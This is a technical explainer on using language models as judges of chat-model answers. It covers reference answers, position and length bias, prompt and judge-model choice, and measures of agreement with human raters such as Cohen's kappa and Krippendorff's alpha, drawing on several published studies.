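A judge can accept a wrong answer to a problem it can solve itself. In one MT-Bench example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 correctly gave the total as $280 when asked directly. When asked to judge two answers, $115 and $295, it wrote out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct.

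Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge with three prompts on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders to make 20 cases. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six, but it often repeated the mistake from the answers it was grading. For the third prompt, GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate call without seeing either answer, and the team included its solution in the judge prompt as a reference. This reduced the failures to three.

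Ten questions are too few to measure failure rates exactly, and current models are far better at mathematics than GPT-4 was in 2023. But some problems will still be near the limit of any judge's ability, and generating an independent solution takes only one extra call per prompt, however many models the evaluator is testing. A reference written by the judge can be wrong, so a checked solution is safer when one exists.

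Reference answers help less with open-ended requests. When the open-weight judges tested by Liu and colleagues were given references written by GPT-4o, their scores rose from 53.5% to 58.0% on the misleading pairs but stayed at about 70% on MT-Bench. For a poem or a birthday message, a reference may even do harm if the judge marks down any answer that differs from it.

### Answer order and longer conversations

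Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so evaluators often run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if GPT-4 picked the same answer both times, and otherwise called a tie. Running each comparison once in a random order, as with human raters, needs half as many judgements and is good enough for ranking models, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

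To judge an answer to a follow-up question, the judge needs to see the earlier part of the conversation. When Zheng and colleagues put the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier answer the user was referring to and sometimes based its verdict on the wrong text. Showing both models' full conversations in one prompt and asking the judge to focus on the second question greatly reduced these errors.

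### From a judge prompt to a score

A short prompt for pairwise comparison could read:

> Below are a user's request, a reference answer and two answers, A and B. Decide which answer serves the user better. Correct facts matter most, then doing what the user asked, then clear writing. Use the reference to check facts, but accept good answers that differ from it. Ignore the order and length of the answers. Explain your decision in two or three sentences, then write VERDICT=A, VERDICT=B or VERDICT=TIE.

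The evaluator's program adds the four texts, sends everything to the judge and searches the reply for the verdict. It then runs the comparison again with the answers swapped. Suppose it compares models X and Y on five prompts:

| Prompt | Verdict with X as answer A | Verdict with X as answer B | Score for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a landlord | A | B | 1 |
| Summary | A | A | 0.5 |
| Extraction | TIE | B | 0.5 |
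| Role play | B | A | 0 |
| Coding | A | B | 1 |

X wins the letter and the coding prompt because the judge chose it in both positions. On the summary, the judge chose whichever answer came first, so the result is a tie. X's win rate is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The program has to record which model was labeled A in each run. If it doesn't swap the labels back, a consistent judge will seem to contradict itself and almost every prompt will end in a tie.

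For single-answer grading, the prompt would describe the six grades from 0 to 5 and ask for a line such as SCORE=4. The chat model's score would be the average of its grades.

Some replies contain no usable verdict. Biskupski and Kleber found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters could reliably put a verdict in brackets or in a small block of structured data. They were less reliable when the verdict had to come at the end of the reply or be the whole reply, so the program should look for it anywhere in the reply. Several models returned "somewhat similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not similar", and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful text. As with failed answers, evaluators should rerun these cases and report how many remain.

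### How much the prompt matters

The choice of judge model usually matters much more than the wording of the prompt. In tests by Liu and colleagues, average agreement with human choices ranged from 60.8% to 67.9% across procedures, and from 50.3%, about the same as guessing, to 84.2% (Llama 3.1 405B) across models. The models' ranking also hardly changed with the procedure, so an evaluator can pick a judge using one simple prompt and refine the prompt later.

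The best procedure on average has the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. More elaborate procedures did worse than the simple prompt. For example, a debate between several copies of the model, each with its own role, needs several calls per verdict, but its verdicts matched human ones only about 62% of the time.

The judge prompts of well-known benchmarks did no better overall than the simple prompt. With GPT-4o as the judge, the simple prompt matched people's judgments on 85.7% of pairs, compared with 83.0% for Arena-Hard's prompt, 82.2% for WildBench's and 81.1% for AlpacaEval's. On the MT-Bench pairs alone, the benchmarks' prompts did better, with 83–84% compared with 80% for the simple prompt. The difference is about eight of 200 pairs, so it is weak evidence, but MT-Bench is also the dataset most like everyday chat. Evaluators should try two or three prompts on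 a sample of their own requests for which people have already judged the responses.

The best prompt also depends on the judge model's size. Biskupski and Kleber found that models with 32 billion parameters or more did best with detailed prompts, especially those with instructions to reason step by step. Most smaller models did better with short instructions or a plain list of criteria. Asking a model to review its own verdict in a second call made nearly every combination worse.

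These results apply more to safety checks than to chat quality. Six of the eight datasets concern unwanted content, such as instructions for crimes, and every label is yes or no. One person wrote all 534 labels, so in borderline cases a judge is scored as correct when it matches that person's opinion.

Liu and colleagues found that a better procedure helped weaker judges more. The best procedure for each dataset raised a small Mistral model's results by 9.4 points on average, but raised Llama 3.1 70B's by only 2.9. Both gains are somewhat inflated, because the best result out of 14 alternatives is partly due to luck. Today's judges are stronger than any of these models, so they may gain even less from a complicated procedure.

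### Choosing the judge model

Evaluators can pay for a proprietary model, run a general open-weight model or use a model trained specifically to judge. The following table shows how often five judges agreed with people when Liu and colleagues tested them with the simple prompt. The memory figures assume two bytes per parameter.

| Judge | Type | Memory for the weights | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
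| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Proprietary | None, the provider runs it | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | General open-weight | 810 GB | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General open-weight | 140 GB | 82.9% |
| OffsetBias | Trained judge, based on Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 80.7% |
| Prometheus 2 | Trained judge, based on Mixtral 8x7B | 93 GB | 65.2% |

All five models are old by now, but the table shows that evaluators could have control over the judge without giving up much accuracy. Llama 3.1 405B was about one point behind GPT-4o. However, it needs a large server, while a small team can start using a proprietary judge the same day and pay only for what it uses. A higher price also doesn't guarantee better quality. In the tests by Biskupski and Kleber, Gemini 1.5 Flash outperformed the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro.

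A much smaller model may reach similar accuracy if it is trained as a judge. Auto-J and the first Prometheus, both from 2023, are early examples that assess answers against explicit criteria. OffsetBias shows that such training can greatly improve agreement with people, which was only 62.1% for its base model. Prometheus 2, however, did worse than its base model, which reached 70.3%.

Prometheus 2 also did poorly in Biskupski and Kleber's tests. The 7B version scored below Qwen2.5 7B, a general model, on all but one dataset. They suggest that it did poorly because it was not trained on the yes/no format and had no reference answers. That partly excuses the model, but it also shows the main weakness of trained judges, which is that they may work well only on tasks similar to their training data, whereas a general model can follow new instructions.

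Some newer judge models are trained to grade more consistently. Yang and colleagues trained FairJudge in three stages. It first learned to apply a written set of criteria, then to ignore changes in order, length and formatting, and was finally rewarded for consistent verdicts in single-answer grading and pairwise comparison. On a test set with human labels, the 8-billion-parameter version agreed with people 76.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for its base model and 72.8% for Qwen2.5 72B, which is nine times as large. These figures come from FairJudge's developers, and the 2-billion-parameter version beat the 4-billion one, so differences of two points may be noise. Still, a small judge that performs this well would let a team grade every training run on a single graphics card.

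Most judges give repeatable verdicts in the short term. Biskupski and Kleber ran 12 models five times at temperature zero, and even the least stable combination of model and prompt gave the same verdict in 95.5% of cases. Small models such as Gemma 2 9B were more consistent than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, though that doesn't mean their verdicts were correct.

For most teams, a large general open-weight model is the best main judge if they can afford to run it. A proprietary model makes sense for occasional evaluations or requests too hard for the open one. A trained judge is worth considering when the volume is high and the tasks stay the same, provided it first does well on the team's own prompts.

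### When a hosted judge changes

A provider can retire a hosted model or update it without changing its name. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, even if the prompts and the judge's instructions are identical.

Suppose a hosted judge gives model A an average of 3.6 out of 5 in spring and model B 3.8 in autumn. The provider updated the judge between the two runs, and the new version gives higher scores, so the developers mistake the difference for an improvement. If they regrade A's old answers with the new version, A gets 3.9, so B is slightly worse.

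Different versions of a judge behave differently. Liu and colleagues tested the May and August 2024 releases of GPT-4o, which matched people 80.7% and 84.5% of the time, respectively, on the misleading pairs. The newer version is the better judge, but switching versions would change some of a team's scores for reasons unrelated to its own models. Zheng and colleagues expected a change of judge to shift single grades more than pairwise verdicts, since a judge that grades higher raises both answers in a pair. But win rates can also shift if the new version favors different qualities in answers.

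When the judge changes, the reliable way to keep scores comparable is to store every answer and grade them all again with the new judge. Subtracting the average shift from the new scores isn't enough, because the new judge may be more generous to some models or scenarios than to others. Evaluators can also choose a dated version of a hosted model, where the provider offers one, and grade the same 100 or so stored answers at the start of each round to see whether the scores move, which would mean the judge has changed.

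An open-weight judge avoids the problem because the evaluator can keep a copy of the weights for as long as necessary. But a judge that stays the same while the tested models improve will eventually have to grade answers it can't check. At that point it is better to replace the judge and grade the stored answers with both the old and new judges, to show how much of the change in scores comes from the judge.

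## Checking the judge against people, answer by answer

An evaluator can test whether a judge model can stand in for people by having both rate the same answers and measuring how often they agree. The agreement rate depends on which answers are in the sample, how the evaluator treats ties, and how often two people would agree. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of votes when ties were included and 85% when they were excluded.

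### Four measures of agreement

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two raters who choose at random between answers A and B will agree half the time, or a third of the time if they can also choose a tie.

Cohen's kappa, or κ, corrects for luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

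Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement rate and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. To find *p*ₑ, the evaluator calculates how often each rater gave each possible verdict, as a share of all items, then multiplies the two raters' shares for each verdict and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as would be expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

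Suppose a person and a judge each flag five of 100 answers as unsafe, but never the same ones. They agree on the 90 answers that neither flagged, so the agreement rate is 90%. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so kappa is slightly below zero. That low score is fair, because the judge flagged none of the answers that the person flagged. But kappa is unstable when one verdict is rare. If three of their five flags had matched, the agreement rate would have risen only to 96%, while kappa would have risen to 0.58.

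In its basic form, kappa treats all mismatches alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of the gap into account:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between grades for the same answer. *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between grades drawn at random from the whole pool. For numerical grades, the disagreement is usually the squared difference. Alpha also works with three or more raters, and when some raters skipped some answers. Like kappa, it can be very low when nearly all the grades are the same, even if the raters seldom disagree.

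Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it ignores any constant difference between them. Suppose a person grades four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a judge grades them 4, 3, 2 and 1:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, with squared differences | 0.71 |
| Correlation | 1.00 |

This judge would be good enough for ranking models, because it takes one point off all of them, but a poor choice for a developer who plans to release a model once its answers average 4. Correlation also tends to rise when the sample includes some terrible answers, since almost any judge can tell those from good ones.

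### GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues calculated two agreement rates for MT-Bench. One covers all votes. The other leaves out every case in which either rater chose a tie. These are the results for the opening questions:

| Raters compared | All votes | κ | Without ties | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and a person | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 grading single answers, and a person | 60% | 0.40 | 85% | 0.70 |
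| Claude v1 comparing pairs, and a person | 54% | 0.31 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Two people | 63% | 0.45 | 81% | 0.62 |
| Two random raters | 33% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The kappas in this table are calculated as if a random rater would choose each verdict equally often. Using the raters' actual verdict frequencies would change the values somewhat.

Leaving out ties removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, and those are the difficult ones. The published figures imply that when either GPT-4 or the person called a tie, both did so only about a third of the time. For pairs of people, the rate was just over a quarter, so people also often disagree with each other about ties.

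Leaving out ties can also make an inconsistent judge look more reliable than it is. Without ties, Claude v1 and GPT-4 each agreed with people 85% of the time, but over all votes Claude was 12 points lower. Claude's verdict often changed with the order of the answers, and each change counted as a tie, so the 85% excludes many of its least reliable verdicts. An evaluator should therefore report both rates and the number of votes used to calculate each.

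Over all votes, GPT-4 matched people slightly more often than two people matched each other, but the difference could be due to chance. On the follow-up questions, two people matched each other 67% of the time, and GPT-4 matched people 66% of the time. These results suggest that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

GPT-4 could agree with people clearly more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than a person. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A on every prompt. Two people picked at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a judge that always picks A will match a random person 80% of the time, 12 points more, because it never picks the minority answer.

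Disagreement between people also limits how well any judge can do, because when two people disagree about a pair, the judge can match only one of them. If people agree on 63% of votes, a judge can reach at most 63% plus half of the remaining 37%, or about 81%, which is the upper bound Zheng and colleagues report for all votes. GPT-4 reached 66%, 15 points below that bound, which left room for a better judge. Without ties, the bound is 90% and GPT-4 was only five points below it.

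More careful human votes might have raised the agreement. GPT-4 matched the votes of the study's authors on 92% of comparisons without ties, although there were only 201 such comparisons. The authors may have read the answers more closely than the other raters did. But they also wrote GPT-4's instructions, so the agreement may instead come from shared criteria.

### Close models are harder to judge

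The 85% is an average over pairs of models, some closely matched and others very unequal. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of votes when the models were closely matched and nearly 100% when they were very unequal. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training and often gave rambling or repetitive answers, so almost anyone could easily choose between those two.

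A developer comparing two versions of the same model should therefore expect agreement closer to 70%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4. The choice of models can also inflate the agreement rate. If half the sample comes from closely matched models with 70% agreement and half from unevenly matched models with 98%, the overall rate is 84%, but the judge still agrees with people only 70% of the time on the close pairs, which are the ones the developer needs help with.

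Evaluators can avoid this by checking the judge on answers from models about as close in quality as the ones they want to compare. They should have at least two people rate every item, because people probably also agree with each other less often when the answers are close. Without knowing how often people agree with each other, an evaluator who finds that the judge agrees with people 70% of the time can't tell whether the judge is weak or the answers are about equally good.

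### Twenty-one judges in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which has 350 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The following table shows eight of the judges:

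| Judge | MT-Bench, agreement without ties | MT-Bench κ | JudgeBench κ | RewardBench κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.6% | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
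| GPT-5.4 mini | 78.8% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

Norman and colleagues stress the gap between the two MT-Bench columns, where a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to luck, since a rater choosing at random among three verdicts would be right a third of the time. But that chance level would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require 71% agreement by chance, which is far too high for three verdicts that raters use about equally often.

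A likelier cause is that the two columns cover different votes. The study defines the agreement rate to exclude items that people called a tie. Its appendix lists a tie as one of three possible verdicts on MT-Bench, so kappa probably includes those items. If a quarter of the human verdicts are ties and the judge almost never calls one, its 85% agreement on the other three quarters becomes 64% agreement on all items. With a chance level of one third, that gives a kappa of 0.46, close to the reported values.

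The JudgeBench results also suggest that the agreement rate and kappa were calculated from different verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher agreement rate than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.84 against 0.88), which would be hard to explain if both measures used the same verdicts. Norman and colleagues are right that evaluators should report kappa as well as the agreement rate, but most of the gap between the two on MT-Bench seems to come from ties rather than from agreement by chance.

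On MT-Bench, the 21 judges' agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.38 to 0.51. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" on a common scale for interpreting kappa. Two people reached only about 0.45 on the opening questions and 0.50 on the follow-ups, so most of the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The comparison is rough because the human values assume a chance level of exactly one third. GPT-4 had already reached 0.49 in 2023 by the same rough method, and three years of better models have hardly raised the figure, probably because the human raters disagree with each other.

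MT-Bench is no longer much use for choosing between strong judges. The best and worst of the 21 judges are 0.13 apart on MT-Bench, compared with 0.60 on JudgeBench. The rankings also differ, with Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 17th on MT-Bench but fifth on JudgeBench.

Testing whether a judge gives the same verdicts when rerun can't replace checking those verdicts against people's. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the judges tested for repeatability, with an alpha of 0.99 between runs on MT-Bench, but its kappa with people was only 0.41. Part of the reason is that it consistently favoured answers in one position.

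### Where GPT-4 fell short of people

Xie and colleagues found a much wider gap between GPT-4 and people in 2023. The table shows how often two people agreed, and how often GPT-4 agreed with the human majority:

| Area | Two people | GPT-4 grading single answers | GPT-4 comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Basic language tasks | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Safety | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
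| Specialist knowledge | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Reasoning | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Multi-turn dialogue | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | **0.63** | **0.41** | **0.43** |

Xie and colleagues give the last average as 0.36, which doesn't match their figures for the six areas. Either way, GPT-4 was at least about 20 points behind. The true gap may be larger, because matching a majority should be easier than matching a single person.

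Some of the gap comes from having four verdicts, with ties split into "equally good" and "equally bad". Raters can disagree about the kind of tie, and raters choosing at random would agree only 25% of the time. At that chance level, kappa is about 0.51 for two people and 0.21 for GPT-4 grading single answers. Xie and colleagues also had to turn GPT-4's grades, from 1 to 10, into verdicts. An answer won only if its grade was above 5 and more than two points higher than its rival's. Grades of 9 and 7 therefore became "equally good", even if the person also preferred the first answer. GPT-4 agreed with people only slightly more when it compared the answers directly, so this rule can't explain most of the gap.

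The low scores for dialogue and reasoning have different causes. In dialogue, people often disagreed with one another, so no judge could have matched them very well. GPT-4 also saw only the previous round of the conversation, while some questions depended on what the user had said ten rounds before. An evaluator can fix this lack of context by changing the judge's prompt.

In reasoning, people agreed with each other 81% of the time, so there was usually a clear verdict, and GPT-4 missed it. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not solve some of the problems itself. When the final answer was correct, it also overlooked small errors in the working that people noticed easily. They concluded that GPT-4 was usable as a judge for text generation and basic language tasks, but not for dialogue, reasoning or specialist knowledge.

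### How the task changes the result

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is separate from JudgeBench and covers many tasks besides chat, such as translation and summarisation. For tasks with fixed categories, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both had an average kappa of 0.28 with the human labels. For graded tasks, GPT-4o's average correlation with human ratings was 0.50.

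These averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 when it judged which of two answers followed an instruction. On QAGS, a dataset about whether summaries are factually consistent with their source, it was 0.72, almost equal to the human upper bound of 0.74. On Topical Chat, a set of conversations, it was 0.05 against an upper bound of 0.58. On DICES, which concerns the safety of conversations, it was −0.24, so GPT-4o agreed with people less often than by chance.

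The upper bound shows how closely single raters match the combined human ratings. On DICES it was only 0.27, so much of the judge's poor agreement with people there comes from the task. On Topical Chat, people agreed fairly well with each other, but the model didn't match their ratings well. An evaluator who sees only the judge's score can't tell whether a low score comes from the task or the model.

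Several features of the study may have lowered the scores. The standard prompt told models not to explain their answers, although explanations and other prompt changes did not consistently improve the results. When a model refused to answer or replied in the wrong format, Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random rating. Refusals were common on safety questions, where the models often gave explanations or warnings instead of a verdict.

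The study also found that all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. One possible reason is that surface features influence both models and non-experts, while experts apply stricter standards from their field. A judge that passes a check against crowd workers may therefore agree less with doctors or lawyers. The models also agreed with people less on text from other models, which is what evaluations of chat models have to judge, than on text written by people.

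Judges do much better when they have a reference answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Three experts and each judge compared every answer with a reference answer and graded it as fully right, partly right or wrong. Pairs of experts had an average kappa of 0.80. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average grade, and 27 of these also had a kappa in or above the human range.

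The nine judges that failed the second step show why correlation isn't enough. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.82 but a kappa of 0.73, clearly below the experts' 0.80. This can happen when a judge ranks answers sensibly but sets the threshold for "partly right" too high or too low.

To define the human range, Han and colleagues grouped each judge with the three experts and calculated how many standard deviations its average kappa was from the experts' average. Judges within one standard deviation counted as human-like, and four that were further above counted as "super-consistent". These labels are less informative than the kappas themselves, because three experts form only three pairs, which is very few for estimating a standard deviation. The number of judges in the top tier also depends on the cut-off, rising from 18 at half a standard deviation to 33 at just under two.

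Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa of the judges, 0.81, but in the tests by Norman and colleagues it came 20th of 21 on MT-Bench and last on JudgeBench. Comparing an answer with a correct reference answer mostly takes careful reading, which a fairly weak model can do. Without the reference, the judge also has to know the answer or share the rater's taste. A judge's kappa on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on the others, so evaluators need to check a judge on the kind of request they will use it for, with the same access to references.

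### Matching people's taste and detecting errors

A judge can agree with people because it recognises the correct answer, favours the same style, or misses the same mistake. Hurried raters miss errors on hard questions, so agreement with them there is weak evidence that a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench to test this separately. They argue that a judge should first consider whether an answer follows the request, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each. Because one model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style. The questions cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The correct verdict comes from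 the known solution, not from a vote.

Each judge was given every pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and failed a pair if it contradicted itself. With the best of the prompts tested, GPT-4o was right on 56.6% of pairs. Tan and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than guessing, which is a little harsh, because a judge that guessed afresh each time would pick the correct answer in both orders on only 25% of pairs. It would reach 50% only if it guessed once per pair and kept the same answer when the order was swapped.

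Judges did much better when they reasoned before giving a verdict. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest. Models have since improved a lot. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the correct verdict more than 95% of the time, even though Norman and colleagues had switched off or sharply limited their reasoning. The two studies scored verdicts differently, and GPT-4o did about ten points better in the later one, but this difference explains only a small part of the rise.

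Judges were about as good at choosing the correct answer as at finding it themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. In mathematics, however, GPT-4o was better at judging than solving (75.0% against 58.9%), perhaps because a wrong step is easier to notice than to avoid. In coding, it was worse at judging (59.5% against 73.8%).

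A model also has particular trouble spotting its own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The new pairs were harder for other models too, which explains some of the fall, but GPT-4o's score fell by less than three points. A developer who uses a model to judge its own answers may therefore miss many of the errors.

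JudgeBench is a hard test because both answers in a pair come from the same strong model, and the wrong one often contains only a subtle error. Mistakes in everyday chat may be easier to find. But the test shows how Llama 3.3 70B can be good at judging whether people will like an answer and poor at judging whether a difficult answer is right. For letters and role play, agreement with people is the more relevant test. For mathematics, code and factual questions, evaluators should also try the judge on pairs where they know which answer is correct. They can make these pairs from their own prompts the way JudgeBench does, as long as a program or an expert can check the solutions.

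### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

None of the agreement measures has a natural pass mark. A kappa of 0.5 may be excellent for judging poems but unacceptable for arithmetic. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the judge represents a group of people about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items.

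Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have each compared the same 100 pairs of answers, and so has the judge. The test has five steps:

1. The evaluator sets Ana's verdicts aside and counts, for each pair, how many of the other two people agree with the judge and how many agree with Ana.
2. The evaluator calculates how often the judge does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the judge. Draws count for both.
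3. A statistical test shows whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a person.
4. The evaluator repeats this for Ben and Carla, and makes the threshold for significance stricter to allow for running three tests.
5. If the judge passes against at least half of the raters, the evaluator can use it in place of a person.

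Suppose the judge does better than Ana on 20 pairs, worse on 15, and equally well on 65. The judge then does at least as well as Ana on 85% of pairs, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 80%. With a margin of 10 points, the judge has to beat 70%, and it is 15 points above that. The standard error of the difference is about 5.9 points, so the judge is about 2.5 standard errors above the required level and passes. Without a margin, it would be only 5 points ahead, which is less than one standard error, and would fail.

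The result therefore depends heavily on the margin. A judge that passes with a margin of 10 points may be slightly worse than the people it replaces, which the evaluator accepts in return for the savings. This is reasonable when choosing between training runs, but less so when evaluating medical advice. Evaluators should set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always choose one that lets the judge pass.

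Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination passed. With up to 24 combinations per dataset, some may have passed by chance, and the correction in step 4 doesn't account for this because it covers only the tests against different raters. An evaluator who tries many prompts should retest the best one on new items.

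To compare several judges, Calderon and colleagues recommend averaging each judge's shares from step 2, such as the 85% against Ana in the example. This average estimates how often a judge is at least as good as a randomly chosen rater. Unlike the number of raters beaten, it distinguishes a narrow win from a large one and doesn't depend on the margin.

The test was designed for cases where the same people have rated every item, which is often impractical with a large panel. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of the items, picks the same number of human ratings for each, and then replaces one of them with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within this mixed panel is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human one. The method still needs at least two human ratings per item, so it can't use votes from a site where only one person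 judges each pair.

About 100 items are often enough for this test. In experiments with real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and the task affected the result most. An evaluator with several scenarios should therefore test the judge on each one separately. The judge can then replace human raters in the scenarios where it passes.

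## Finding and correcting the judge's errors

A judge model can make random mistakes, which it may not repeat on the next run, and systematic ones, such as favouring the longer answer every time. Repeating a judgement helps only with random mistakes, so evaluators have to test for each systematic error separately.

| Error | How to detect it | Correction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Send the judge the same comparison several times | Take the majority verdict | One more call for each repeat |
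| Position bias | Swap the answers | Show them in random order, or judge both orders | Nothing, or twice the calls |
| Length bias | Lengthen an answer without adding content | Estimate the effect of length and remove it | Little computing, but useful detail may lose credit |
| Style bias | Show the same content with and without formatting | Remove the formatting, or estimate its effect | Tables and code become harder to read, or a large number of verdicts |
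| Self-preference | Compare the scores that different judges give the same model | Use a judge from an unrelated family, or several judges | One set of calls for each extra judge |

### Random error

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each on 761 MT-Bench comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha across each judge's runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3 32B. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons.

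Judges repeat their verdicts much more reliably at temperature zero. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges at this setting and found an average repeatability of 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, where 1 means identical verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier advise against temperature zero because it lowered their judges' accuracy on a set of summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the source. But the drop was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the typical variation between runs, so it is weak evidence against the setting.

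Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy on the same summaries by 1.2 points for Qwen3, 2.3 for Llama and 2.5 for DeepSeek, and took three times as much computing.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated 29 comparisons 50 times each with two small OpenAI judges. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict. The questions fell into two groups, with an average of about 3% on 14 of them and about 24% on the other 15, which were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning. At temperature zero, the overall average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

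These rates are probably higher than in most evaluations, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so some of the changes may come from position bias.

One run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90%, and 11 runs 95%. Running each comparison three times and repeating only those where the verdicts differ therefore takes fewer runs than repeating every comparison. Even 50 runs show only which answer the judge usually picks, which may be the worse one.

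For ranking models, new prompts are a better use of the budget than repeated runs or extra human raters.

### Position bias

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Norman and colleagues also showed judges every pair in both orders, and measured how far the share of wins for one position differed from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose its favoured position 69% of the time. Qwen was the most biased judge and also the most repeatable. Some larger recent models were biased too, including DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) and GPT-5.4 (0.083).

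This measure can miss biases that cancel out. A judge that favours the first answer in coding and the second in role play could score zero. Counting how often the verdict changes when the answers swap places avoids this problem. For the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested this way, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where one model wrote both answers and the choice is harder. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder set.

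Older open-weight judges can be far worse. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026) used 4-bit copies of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 as judges. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% for Gemma 2.

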